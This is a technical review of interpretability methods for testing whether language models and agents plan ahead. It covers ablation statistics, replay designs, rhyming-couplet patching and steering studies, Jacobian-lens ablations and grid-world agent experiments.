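To find out whether an ablation harms planning more than acting, a researcher might subtract the fall on one-step tasks from the fall on many-step tasks. This can mislead when one of the starting scores is near 0% or 100%. Suppose an ablation divides the odds of success (successes per failure) by about five on every kind of task:

| Task | Before | After | Fall in points |
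|---|---|---|---|
| Easy one-step task | 99% | 95% | 4 |
| Medium many-step task | 60% | 22% | 38 |
| Very hard many-step task | 5% | 1% | 4 |

The success rate seems to fall almost ten times as much on the medium task as on the easy one, though the change in odds is the same. It seems to fall very little on the hardest task because it was already low.

Comparing odds doesn't fully solve the problem, because errors still compound over many steps. When per-step reliability falls from 0.98 to 0.95, the odds of success fall by a factor of 2.6 on a one-step task and 3.6 on a 20-step task. An analyst would again see extra harm on the long task even though there is no planning deficit. It is safer to make the one-step tasks hard enough that the intact agent scores about the same on one-step and many-step tasks, and to compare the many-step result with the success rate that the one-step result predicts.

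### Two abilities in one planning score

A planning score can also combine abilities that an ablation affects differently. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from three families on ACPBench-Hard, a version of ACPBench in which models write their own answers. It has eight kinds of question, with 130 items each. The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates hidden abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers.

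The best simple account had two abilities. Huang and colleagues call one operational reasoning, which covers whether an action is possible now and what it would change. They call the other structural enumeration, which covers what the agent could eventually reach and which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. In their model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

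where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the item's difficulties on each, and σ turns any number into a probability. Because the two parts multiply, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. The model's prediction error on held-out answers was 0.325, compared with 0.357 for a model with a single ability and 0.353 for one in which two abilities could offset each other. Allowing four abilities reduced it only to 0.319.

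The same drop in accuracy after ablation can have different causes. If the operational part is 0.9 and the enumeration part is 0.6, the agent answers their product, 54% of questions, correctly. Lowering the operational part to 0.6 reduces this to 36%, and so does lowering the enumeration part to 0.4. In the first case, the agent has become worse at judging what a move does now, which is closer to one-step skill than to foresight. Researchers should therefore report scores for each kind of question as well as the average.

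Operational reasoning improved with larger models and written reasoning, but structural enumeration hardly changed. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a full list of reachable states, its accuracy on questions about reachable states rose from 56.9% to 70.0%, and in the fitted model only structural enumeration improved. This further supports treating the two abilities as separate. But accuracy on questions about necessary facts didn't rise, so "structural enumeration" may cover more than one skill. The models also answered questions about plans but did not act on them as agents.

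Accuracy also depended heavily on the answer format. On questions about which actions could ever become possible, models were 63.0% accurate when answering yes or no but 2.8% accurate when writing the answer themselves. Comparing yes-or-no one-step questions with written plans would therefore mix the effect of answer format with the effect of planning.

### Free runs and replay

In a free run, the agent acts on its own choices from start to finish. This shows how much an ablation matters in use, but one early change can alter everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. Scores from single runs of the same agent over all 500 problems varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

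Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick its most likely token, did not make the runs identical. In one pair, the agent wrote the same 93 tokens and then "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. It then searched a single file in the first run and a whole directory in the second, and solved the problem only in the second. An ablation could likewise change whether the agent succeeds just by changing one harmless word.

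Replay prevents errors from building up across steps by fixing the history. The researcher records a run without any ablation, then gives the model the recorded history up to each step, once without an ablation and once with each ablation. They note the action the model chooses each time, but continue with the action from the original run. The intact and ablated models are therefore compared on the same decisions.

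The recorded history can also make planning unnecessary. If it shows the agent walking steadily towards the key, the ablated model can continue in the same direction. A researcher could reduce this problem by leaving earlier moves out of the prompt, as Okcu and colleagues did in their grid-world study. Replay also never tests whether the agent can recover from its own mistakes. Using both replay and free runs would show how much of the harm comes from single decisions and how much from their consequences.

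The effect of an intervention can also depend on the step. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, skipped single layers while models processed recorded agent runs. In one coding run, skipping a middle or deep layer had little effect on Qwen3's later predictions in the first turn but a much larger effect by the fourth. Researchers should therefore compare arms at the same step. Cui and Luo measured changes in activations and predictions, which may be large even when the chosen action stays the same.

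Aghzal and colleagues argue that agents need new interpretability methods because existing ones assume that a few components or token positions cause the behaviour, that the runs being compared share a baseline, and that nothing outside the model affects the result. In their web study, they tried to create matched pairs by deleting the agent's chosen action from the list of available ones. The agent then invented an element in only 38% of cases, and the two runs were no longer comparable after one step. Their best intervention on attention heads and feedforward layers corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones.

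Replay partly answers the objection about baselines, since all arms receive the same history. Another of their own results counts against the view that no small target can control an agent's choices. Steering along one probe's direction removed up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled only 7% of the valid ones. The share removed fell to 58% when they changed the layout of the action list, so researchers should vary the layout of the agent's input as well as its output format.

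### How long a written plan matters

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, used replay to measure how much a written plan affects an agent's later activations. Llama-3.1-70B carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. Before its second action, a message asked it to list the steps it would take. The researchers then replayed the same actions and observations without this request and the plan that followed. Just before each action, they compared the activations from the two versions:

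contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B),

where h_A comes from the history with the plan and h_B from the history without it. A contrast of 0 means that the two activations point in the same direction.

Across 80 tasks and 15 layers, the average contrast was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell similarly, from 0.382 to 0.068. Before the plan, the contrast was practically zero, as it should be when the two histories are identical.

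The fall does not show that the model forgot its plan. The two histories also differed in length, token positions and conversational structure, any of which could affect the contrast. After the first action, the history without the plan also contained the agent's replayed thoughts, which could repeat parts of the plan. This repetition may have made the activations more similar.

Both versions of the history need the same edits. When Mehta and Datta removed the thoughts from only one version with a reasoning model, they found a contrast of 0.02 at one layer before the model had written any plan.

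In Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before each action, the contrast instead grew over time, to about 0.13 at the last measured actions. This result came from only 15 tasks with longer runs, so it isn't a controlled comparison with Llama, but it shows that the contrast doesn't always fall rapidly. An ablation test that covered only one step after the plan could give opposite impressions of the two models.

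Other tests by Mehta and Datta suggest that agents need more than the plan's text. Llama-3.1-70B completed 56.7% of runs with its full history, 22.0% when the researchers kept only the instructions and the four latest messages, and 20.7% when they also kept the plan. They had lost the results for individual tasks and could not calculate error bars, but the gap between full and shortened histories is large.

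### When the agent can read its plan again

An agent can recover a plan from its own earlier text, so a written plan can hide the effect of an ablation. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed how strongly such text can influence a choice. Three models reasoned in writing about their next move in the board game four-in-a-row, then chose again after the researchers deleted parts of that reasoning. Deleting the concluding paragraphs changed at most 2.1% of moves. Deleting everything about the chosen move as well changed 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of moves in the three models, while deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move instead changed at most 1.2%.

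Most of the text's influence on the model's choice came from paragraphs about the move's immediate results. When Chen and colleagues put only those paragraphs back, the share of changed moves fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper look-ahead lowered the share by at most another 2.1 points. A long written discussion of future moves is therefore poor evidence that the model chose its move by looking far ahead.

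To find out whether the agent is rereading its plan, researchers can run the targeted and random ablations both with and without the plan's text. If the targeted ablation does more harm than the random one only when the text is missing, the agent was probably recovering the plan by reading it. To remove the plan, researchers should replace its text with unrelated material of the same length and delete any repetition of it from later thoughts. They should not forbid written reasoning, because the agent may then fail even without ablation. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, even large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers in one turn when they had to answer directly.

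### Comparing the same tasks

Every arm of the test should use the same tasks, with the same starting positions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each task and then the uncertainty of the average difference:

SE = √(Var(d)/n),

where d is the difference on one task and n is the number of tasks. This removes much of the noise from some tasks being harder than others.

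For example, suppose an agent solves 62 of 100 mazes under a random ablation and 50 under the targeted one. Treating these as separate samples gives a difference of 12 points with a standard error of 7.0, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Suppose also that 18 mazes were solved only under the random ablation, 6 only under the targeted one, and the other 76 had the same result under both. Pairing the results by maze reduces the standard error to 4.8 points, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 21 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to more than two conditions, so researchers can analyse intact, targeted and random runs together.

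Steps within a task are not independent. A test with 100 mazes of 20 steps each has 2,000 decisions, but one confusing maze can cause many errors in a row. If the correlation between steps in the same maze is 0.2, the 2,000 decisions carry about as much information as 417 independent ones, and the true standard error is 2.2 times what a step-by-step calculation gives. Miller found that the corresponding ratio of standard errors was 3.05 on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

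The remedy is to resample whole tasks:

1. Draw 100 mazes at random from the original 100, allowing repeats.
2. For each maze drawn, include all its steps and runs in every arm.
3. Recalculate the difference between arms.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same for questions with several paraphrases, resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

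Running each maze several times reduces a different source of noise, the variation between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, reports a task on which the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. In one of Mehta and Datta's steering experiments, the first three sets of runs showed a gain of 8.9 points and the next two showed a loss of 10.0 points. Researchers should average the runs of each maze before comparing arms.

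Extra runs on each maze help less and less, because they don't reduce the variation between mazes. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per task cut the variance of the average score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point difference on their 500 problems takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 36. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to save runs, because this changes the behaviour under study.

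To allow for differences between random directions, the researcher averages each direction's results over all the mazes before calculating the p-value described earlier. If the one-step and long tasks come from the same mazes, each resample should keep the two kinds of task from a given maze together. The researcher can then calculate the uncertainty of the planning deficit, which is the harm on long tasks beyond what the one-step results predict.

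## Experiments on planning within a single answer

Most of the causal evidence on latent planning comes from language models writing a single piece of text, such as a line of verse or the answer to a question. These models are not acting as agents, and no environment responds to what they write. Planning here means preparing for a word or conclusion that comes later in the same text.

Researchers intervene on these models by steering, removal or activation patching, which copies an activation from another run. Patching and steering can show that an inserted plan is sufficient to change the output, but only removal directly tests whether the model needs a plan at that location.

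### The rhyming-couplet test

In the rhyming-couplet test, researchers give a model the first line of a couplet and let it write the second. The rhyme comes last, but the rest of the line has to lead up to it, so the test can reveal both forward and backward planning. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, as Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the plan?*. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. Suppressing them made the model use other rhymes much more often, and the words before the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

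Suppressing the "rabbit" features comes close to a removal test. The model needed them to end the line with "rabbit", but it could still rhyme without them. Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence is also limited to a few examples from one closed model.

Later studies compare two tokens, the last word of the first line and the line break after it. The line break is the better place to look for a plan. It has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme must have come from elsewhere, whereas the last word's activation carries that word's sound whether or not the model plans.

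### Redirecting the rhyme

*Where's the Plan?* examined 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. It trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, and tested them on 200 more. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break was clearly more accurate than one at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one.

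The paper then patched activations between pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". It copied an activation from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". It used five pairs, with 20 samples for each. The table shows the percentage of second lines with the new rhyme when the paper patched every layer at one token.

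| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly to patching at the line break. Patching one layer at a time there produced a peak rate of 0.63 at layer 33 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). Around layer 30, the effect of patching the last word dropped sharply as the effect at the line break rose. The model had apparently moved the rhyme information from the last word to the line break by that depth.

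Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Replacing their outputs at the line break produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines. A stricter test changed only what these heads took from the last word and produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the peak rate from patching the whole activation. Replacing only one to three of the heads had almost no effect, and replacing random sets of heads had none. The 90% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only five pairs of prompts.

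These results don't establish that Gemma-3-27B needs the information at the line break. In the control runs, replacing the last word's activation with zeros or with an activation from an unrelated sentence almost never produced the new rhyme, so disruption alone does not explain it. But a test of necessity would disrupt the activation at the line break and measure whether the old rhyme survived. The patch also replaced all 5,376 numbers in the activation, so it does not show that a few directions carry the rhyme.

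Steering with a difference of means uses a single direction. Maar and colleagues tested it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the difference between the mean activations for first lines ending in two different sounds, and added 1.5 times that difference at one token. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, steering gave the same pattern as patching. Steering at the line break in Gemma 3 27B produced the new rhyme in about 85% to 95% of lines across layers 30 to 40, but it had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

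### Why the couplet studies reach different conclusions

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters, while *Where's the Plan?* finds a planning site at the line break in just one model. Their measurements largely agree. In both studies, interventions at the last word of the first line worked in nearly all models, and interventions at the line break worked in very few. Maar and colleagues count the effect at the last word as evidence of planning, but *Where's the Plan?* interprets it as the model looking back at the rhyme word as it writes. An edit at the last word may only change which sound the first line seems to end with, so its effect is weak evidence that the model has chosen an ending in advance.

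The disagreement about backward planning is more substantial. Maar and colleagues tested whether the wording of a second line leads up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model finish what was left. One fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", which had originally ended in "trick" to rhyme with "brick". All the models completed the fragments with the original rhyme sound more often than chance. When the second line had been steered toward a new rhyme, they completed its fragment with the new sound at similar rates. The first line had not changed, so its topic can't fully explain the result.

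Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets from five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and added the features for another rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of lines, compared with ordinary rhyming accuracy of about 60%, which is evidence of forward planning. They then removed the last word from both the original and the steered second lines, and asked the model to complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so the steered wording had not made that rhyme more likely.

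The two tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model towards the new sound when it chose the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the steering and the first line, so only the wording could favour the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of them. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement, and running both tests on the same lines would show how much.

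Both studies suggest that any planning covers only a short stretch of text. In Qwen-3, features that signal the approaching end of a line make the model attend back to the end of the first line, so the rhyme has little influence until the second line is nearly finished. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads also mattered mainly towards the end of the second line. A model that works this way could set up a phrase such as "in the night" without planning the whole line.

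### Removing the features for a planned word

Hanna and Ameisen's clearest removal test involves an even shorter plan, in which the model must choose "a" or "an" before writing the noun that follows. Qwen-3 14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". On the prompts each model got right, the researchers set the features for the planned noun to zero. This lowered the probability of the correct article when it was "an" but hardly changed it when it was "a".

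This asymmetry makes sense because "a" is far more common than "an". A model that writes "a" by default needs the upcoming noun only when it should write "an" instead. An agent's planning directions might likewise matter only when the right move differs from its default, in which case averaging over all mazes would understate the effect of ablating them.

The control was less decisive for removal than for boosting, because zeroing random features active at the same token also occasionally did harm. On prompts that a model got wrong, multiplying the planning features by five greatly improved performance on "an", while boosting random features did not help.

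They also tested whether a feature for "accountant" directly raises the score of "an", with no further computation. When they froze the model's other features so that only direct effects remained, zeroing the planning features did much less harm. Much of the effect therefore passed through later features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

Larger models planned better, and not only because they got more answers right. Smaller models could correctly calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer planning features active when they failed to write "an" than when they succeeded. In Qwen-3 14B, many planning features were active in both cases.

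This experiment tests backward planning by removing features, but the plan extends only slightly beyond the next word. The researchers also selected features separately for each prompt, so the result does not identify one small set of directions that the model uses for planning in general.

### How the Jacobian lens selects directions

In July 2026, Anthropic published a much broader removal experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). Gurnee and colleagues looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, assigns every token in the model's vocabulary one direction at each layer.

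The lens measures how a small change to an activation affects the model's final-layer activations at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. The researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 ordinary texts:

J = E[∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t.

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and E means the average. Multiplying J by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores gives one row per vocabulary token. The row for "spider" is the direction in which a small change to the activation would, on average, most increase the score of "spider" at the current position or a later one. Averaging is meant to keep a general readiness to say the word and discard effects specific to one text.

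The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so the lens directions together may span the whole space, and removing all of them could erase the entire activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that can be built from a small number of lens directions, typically no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

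Swapping lens directions can redirect a plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens had already shown "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped the component for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. In another example, they gave the model a history of choices between A and B and told it whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. Swapping the directions for repeating and switching reversed its next choice. This is closer to an agent's decision, but no environment responded to the choice.

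The method also worked on questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, such swaps gave the intended new answer 70% of the time across 50 questions. In a related test, the researchers found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, and split it into a J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed 61% of answers, although it typically held only 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the rest changed 28% of answers, but this fell to 6% when the researchers kept the J-space part at its original value.

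### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most active lens directions at each token and layer in a chosen band by removing the activation's component along each direction. They did not ablate directions whose tokens were among the ten most likely next tokens in a run without ablation, to avoid simply preventing the model from saying its answer.

The removed set therefore changes from token to token and from layer to layer, and over a long answer it may include hundreds of directions. The experiment tests whether the model needs its currently active lens directions, not one fixed subspace of rank 10. The exemption also covers only likely next tokens. Removing the direction for a rhyme word early in a line could make the model less able to say that word later, even if the word had no influence on the rest of the line.

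The researchers used light, medium and heavy ablations, which differed in the range of layers affected. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from near-perfect to near zero. In ordinary text, the ablation disturbed most next-token predictions much less. Results on a set of 14 tasks also varied widely:

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammar |
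| Scores well below those of the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions, multi-step reasoning, translation, writing sonnets |
| Less harm with written reasoning than without it | School maths problems, answered both ways |

Performance held up on some tasks, so the ablation did not damage everything equally. However, most of those tasks require only a choice or a short extract, while many of the tasks where performance fell require the model to write its own text. Huang and colleagues' results on planning questions, described earlier, showed how much answer format alone can matter. Writing sonnets is the task most likely to involve planning ahead, but its scores also reflect vocabulary, metre and style.

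The maths result fits the idea that a model can keep intermediate steps in the text it writes instead of in its activations, just as an agent can fall back on its written plan.

Anthropic's plain-language summary says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without the J-space, which is a broader claim than the evidence from 14 tasks supports. The summary also says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space, yet scores on trivia questions fell below Haiku's.

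### What the controls matched

Gurnee and colleagues used different controls for different outcomes:

| Outcome | Control | What it matched |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions and ordinary text | Random directions | The medium band of layers |
| The 14 tasks | No random ablation, with intact Haiku 4.5 as a reference | Not applicable |
| Descriptions of experience | Several alternatives, including other directions strongly aligned with the activation | Size of the change at every token and layer |
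| Avoiding a word implied by a sentence | Lens direction for another concept of the same category | Size of the change |

The control for two-step questions is the most relevant to reasoning, but the paper does not report whether ablating the random directions moved activations as far as ablating the chosen ones. If the researchers matched only the number of directions, the random ablation probably moved activations much less, for the geometric reasons given earlier.

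Equal size might not make random directions a fair control either. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that in several open models, lens directions tend to grow from layer to layer much more than random directions do. Principal components also grew strongly, and in Qwen3-14B they matched the lens directions after the fifth, so they would make a fairer control.

Gurnee and colleagues used their strictest controls in an experiment that had little to do with planning. They asked the model to describe its experience and measured how often it used language about feelings and sensations. Removing the J-space greatly reduced such language on stream-of-consciousness prompts, while control changes of the same size left it near its usual level. At each token, some controls weakened the one or ten directions most aligned with the activation, chosen from sparse-autoencoder features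 or from activations on unrelated text. Applying the same controls to the 14 tasks would give much better evidence about reasoning.

The word-avoidance experiment tested one concept at a time. For example, a sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France without naming it, and the model had to name either France or a different country. Across 63 such items, removing the implied concept's direction in the early part of the workspace band hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept, but the model failed about five times as often when it had to avoid it. An equally large change to the direction of another concept in the same category had a significantly smaller effect. This is good evidence that the model needed the direction to avoid the concept but not to name it, though avoiding a word takes less foresight than planning a route.

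### An outside review and tests on open models

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Maar's co-authors, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he accepts the central claim that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and finds the examples of the couplet and the choice between A and B especially persuasive. He is less convinced by some of the finer claims about the J-space. He also expects lens directions to be noisy approximations of the concepts the model uses. If so, removing a direction would remove only part of the concept, and pushing harder against it would also amplify the error.

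Nanda and two collaborators repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They replicated the multilingual results but not the poetry or arithmetic results. Nanda suggests that experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities could explain the failures. The poetry result also fits the finding in *Where's the Plan?* that Qwen3 models made almost no causal use of rhyme information at the line break.

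On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had a weak effect in Qwen, and swapping the final answer always worked better. The direction for an intermediate concept, such as France, might therefore change the answer only because it resembles the direction for the answer, such as Paris. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence against this explanation in Sonnet 4.5, where swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swaps of the answer. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy to require two steps.

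Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, removed directions as well as swapping them, in Qwen3.6-27B and in two models that run the same layers several times. In one experiment, removing a single lens direction appeared to have no effect, but removing ten had an effect. A null result from ablating one direction may therefore mean only that the ablation removed too little.

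One of these models, Ouro-2.6B, runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Wang and Reid found that each pass tended to rebuild the concepts that an ablation had removed, so an ablation worked only if it covered every remaining pass. Researchers have to guard against the same kind of recovery in ordinary models.

*JLence* (2026), a small reproduction on GitHub, had a negative result. Removing a fixed subspace of 40 lens-derived directions from Gemma-2-9b reduced multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing a matched random subspace reduced it by 31.8%, so there was little sign of a specific effect. Simpler abilities fell by 17.4% with the lens-derived subspace removed and by 42.9% with the random one removed. Reasoning also did not collapse in two smaller Qwen models when the project removed directions chosen separately for each input.

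This project provides weaker evidence than the other studies because it was informal and estimated the lens from small amounts of text. It also ablated a fixed subspace, whereas Anthropic's ablation followed the active concepts from token to token. But ablating a fixed subspace is closer to testing a few fixed planning directions. Without the random arm, the 35.6% fall would have looked like strong evidence that reasoning depends on the J-space.

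## Experiments on agents that act, and how to read a null result

As of December 2026, no known experiment has removed a few planning directions from an acting language-model agent and compared the loss of planning with the loss from matched random removals. The evidence on agents is therefore indirect. Some experiments remove directions but measure something other than planning. Others study how an agent chooses its moves, but copy or add activations instead of removing them. Several of these experiments had null results, meaning that the intervention had no detectable effect. A null result can occur because the agent doesn't use the directions in question, but it can also have many other causes.

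### The nearest designs

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) came closest to the full test in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave seven open-weight models a web address and a tool for fetching the page, and recorded whether each model called the tool. Choosing whether to call the tool is a single decision, so the results aren't direct evidence about planning, but the design would suit a planning test.

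The researchers computed the difference between the mean activations for two versions of the same requests, at the last token before the model began to write. They projected this direction out of the activations at every layer, token and generation step. In a control arm, they did the same with a random direction at right angles to the first. They split the requests into five groups and tested each group in turn, using only the other four to find the direction and choose its layer. They fixed these choices and the random direction before running the test group, then compared the two arms request by request.

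A planning test would need a stronger control. This one removes the same number of directions as the targeted removal, but it very probably doesn't move the activations by the same amount, and it uses only one random direction per group.

In a separate steering comparison, Nawal and colleagues added the chosen and random directions at equal doses. They called a control saturated, and the result inconclusive, if the random direction alone had pushed the rate of tool calls about as far as it could go. Two models had saturated controls, and a third was at the floor. In these three models, the effects of the chosen and random directions differed by 0.0, 0.2 and 0.0 percentage points, and two of the 95% intervals ran from 0.0 to 0.0. The rate had no room to change, so these figures should not be read as precise null results. One remedy is to use a weaker dose. For two models, the researchers also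 examined their weakest dose, at which the random direction shifted the rate by at most 5 points.

Random directions can also ruin an agent's performance. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) took activations from one robot task and injected them into a robot-control model while it performed another. Injecting random vectors of the same length, as a control, lowered the success rate from 95% to 30% on one set of tasks and from 92% to 0% on another. On the second set, a targeted injection could not have lowered the success rate any further than the random one did. The robot's movements still differed between the two kinds of injection. Activations from the other task made it carry out that task, while random vectors made it move incoherently. Researchers testing a maze agent should likewise record where the agent goes when it fails.

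*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared targeted and random projections in agents that act, but edited the models' weights instead of their activations. The agents were trained in two stages, first to model the environment and then to choose actions. The paper deleted the main output directions of the first stage's weight change from the second stage's weight change. This caused essentially no loss in performance, even with 500 directions deleted.

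A reverse test kept only those 500 directions of the second weight change. The agents then scored 60.4 on familiar tasks and 56.8 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 50.3 and 49.5 for a matched random projection. The directions therefore carried some information useful for acting. Removing them did no harm, so a removal test alone would not have shown this.

### Maps and moves in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues studied what gpt-oss-20b represents as it moves through a grid. They trained probes to identify each cell as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside the grid. On 11 × 11 grids, a nonlinear probe was right 75.7% of the time and a linear one 39.1%. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with the nonlinear probe's maps. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on those maps, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid.

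The gap between the two probes matters for ablation. If a linear probe recovers only a small part of the map, removing the directions it finds will probably leave most of the map in place. An agent that still finds its way afterwards may be using the rest.

The researchers decoded upcoming moves with a small transformer that took the activations at three tokens as input. It predicted all the moves at once, so it could not work out later moves from its earlier predictions. From activations before the written reasoning, it got the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for blind guessing. The real margin is probably smaller, because routes often run straight, so guessing the same direction five times would also beat 0.1%. A transformer decoder also doesn't provide a direction to remove.

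Arghal and colleagues then tested whether activation patching could change the agent's move. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids by moving the agent or the goal so that no optimal move in one grid was optimal in the other, and kept only the pairs where the model chose an optimal move in both. They copied activations from one run into the other at one of four places: all the grid's tokens, only the changed cells, the tokens just before the written reasoning, or those just after it.

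Patching a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the chosen move in 456 runs. Patching all layers together changed it every time, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the move. When the researchers patched between runs that called for the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 cases, so this patching did not disrupt the model.

If the 456 runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of changed moves would be about 0.7%, low enough to rule out all but rare effects. But this limit applies only to the layers and tokens tested, and the original information can still affect the move after a single-layer patch. For example, if a researcher patches the grid's tokens at layer 15, information about the original grid has already reached later tokens in earlier layers and can still determine the move.

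The all-layer patch replaces the activations of every grid token at every layer, which is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. Its success confirms that the patching software works and that the move can change, but it doesn't show where the model computes its route. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across layers, but several complete copies of it would produce the same results.

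### Editing activations and editing text

Okcu and colleagues used the same model in a fixed 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They edited activations over the last 12 tokens of the written reasoning, then forced the model to choose a move.

| Edit | Cases where the model switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of equal length | 3.6% |
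| Replace a low-rank part of the activations with that from another run | None |
| Replace the activations of all 12 tokens at the best layer | 20.8% |
| Add a sentence asserting that the move is correct | 62.5% to 100% |

The chosen direction did no better than the random one, but this did not directly test what the researchers had decoded. Their readout at these tokens predicted how strongly the model favoured its top move, whichever move that was. Its rank correlation was 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. The model could rely on a signal that it has nearly decided, even if changing that signal cannot switch its move from "left" to "right".

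Replacing all 12 tokens changed the move in 25.0% of cases. In 20.8% of all cases, the new move was the intended one, meaning the move from the other run. About 83% of the changes were therefore to the intended move, whereas switching at random among the three other moves would give a third. Skipping one attention or feedforward block changed the move in up to 29.2% of cases, but this edit had no intended move, so it measures only disruption.

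The rest of the written reasoning may explain why the 12-token replacement did not work more often. The median reasoning text was 1,480 tokens long, and the model usually settled on its move about halfway through. Most of the text that supported the original move was therefore still in the context.

Changing the text had much larger effects. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another, the model gave the move favoured by the reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that went with the prompt. Adding one sentence switched the move every time when the model gave its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6% of cases, so the extra text alone does not explain the effect.

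The text edit was much broader than the steering edit. A sentence that names a move creates new activations at every layer and at several tokens, while the steering edit added one direction at existing tokens. The text edit also stated the answer outright. These results therefore don't mean that text matters more than activations, because text affects the model only through activations.

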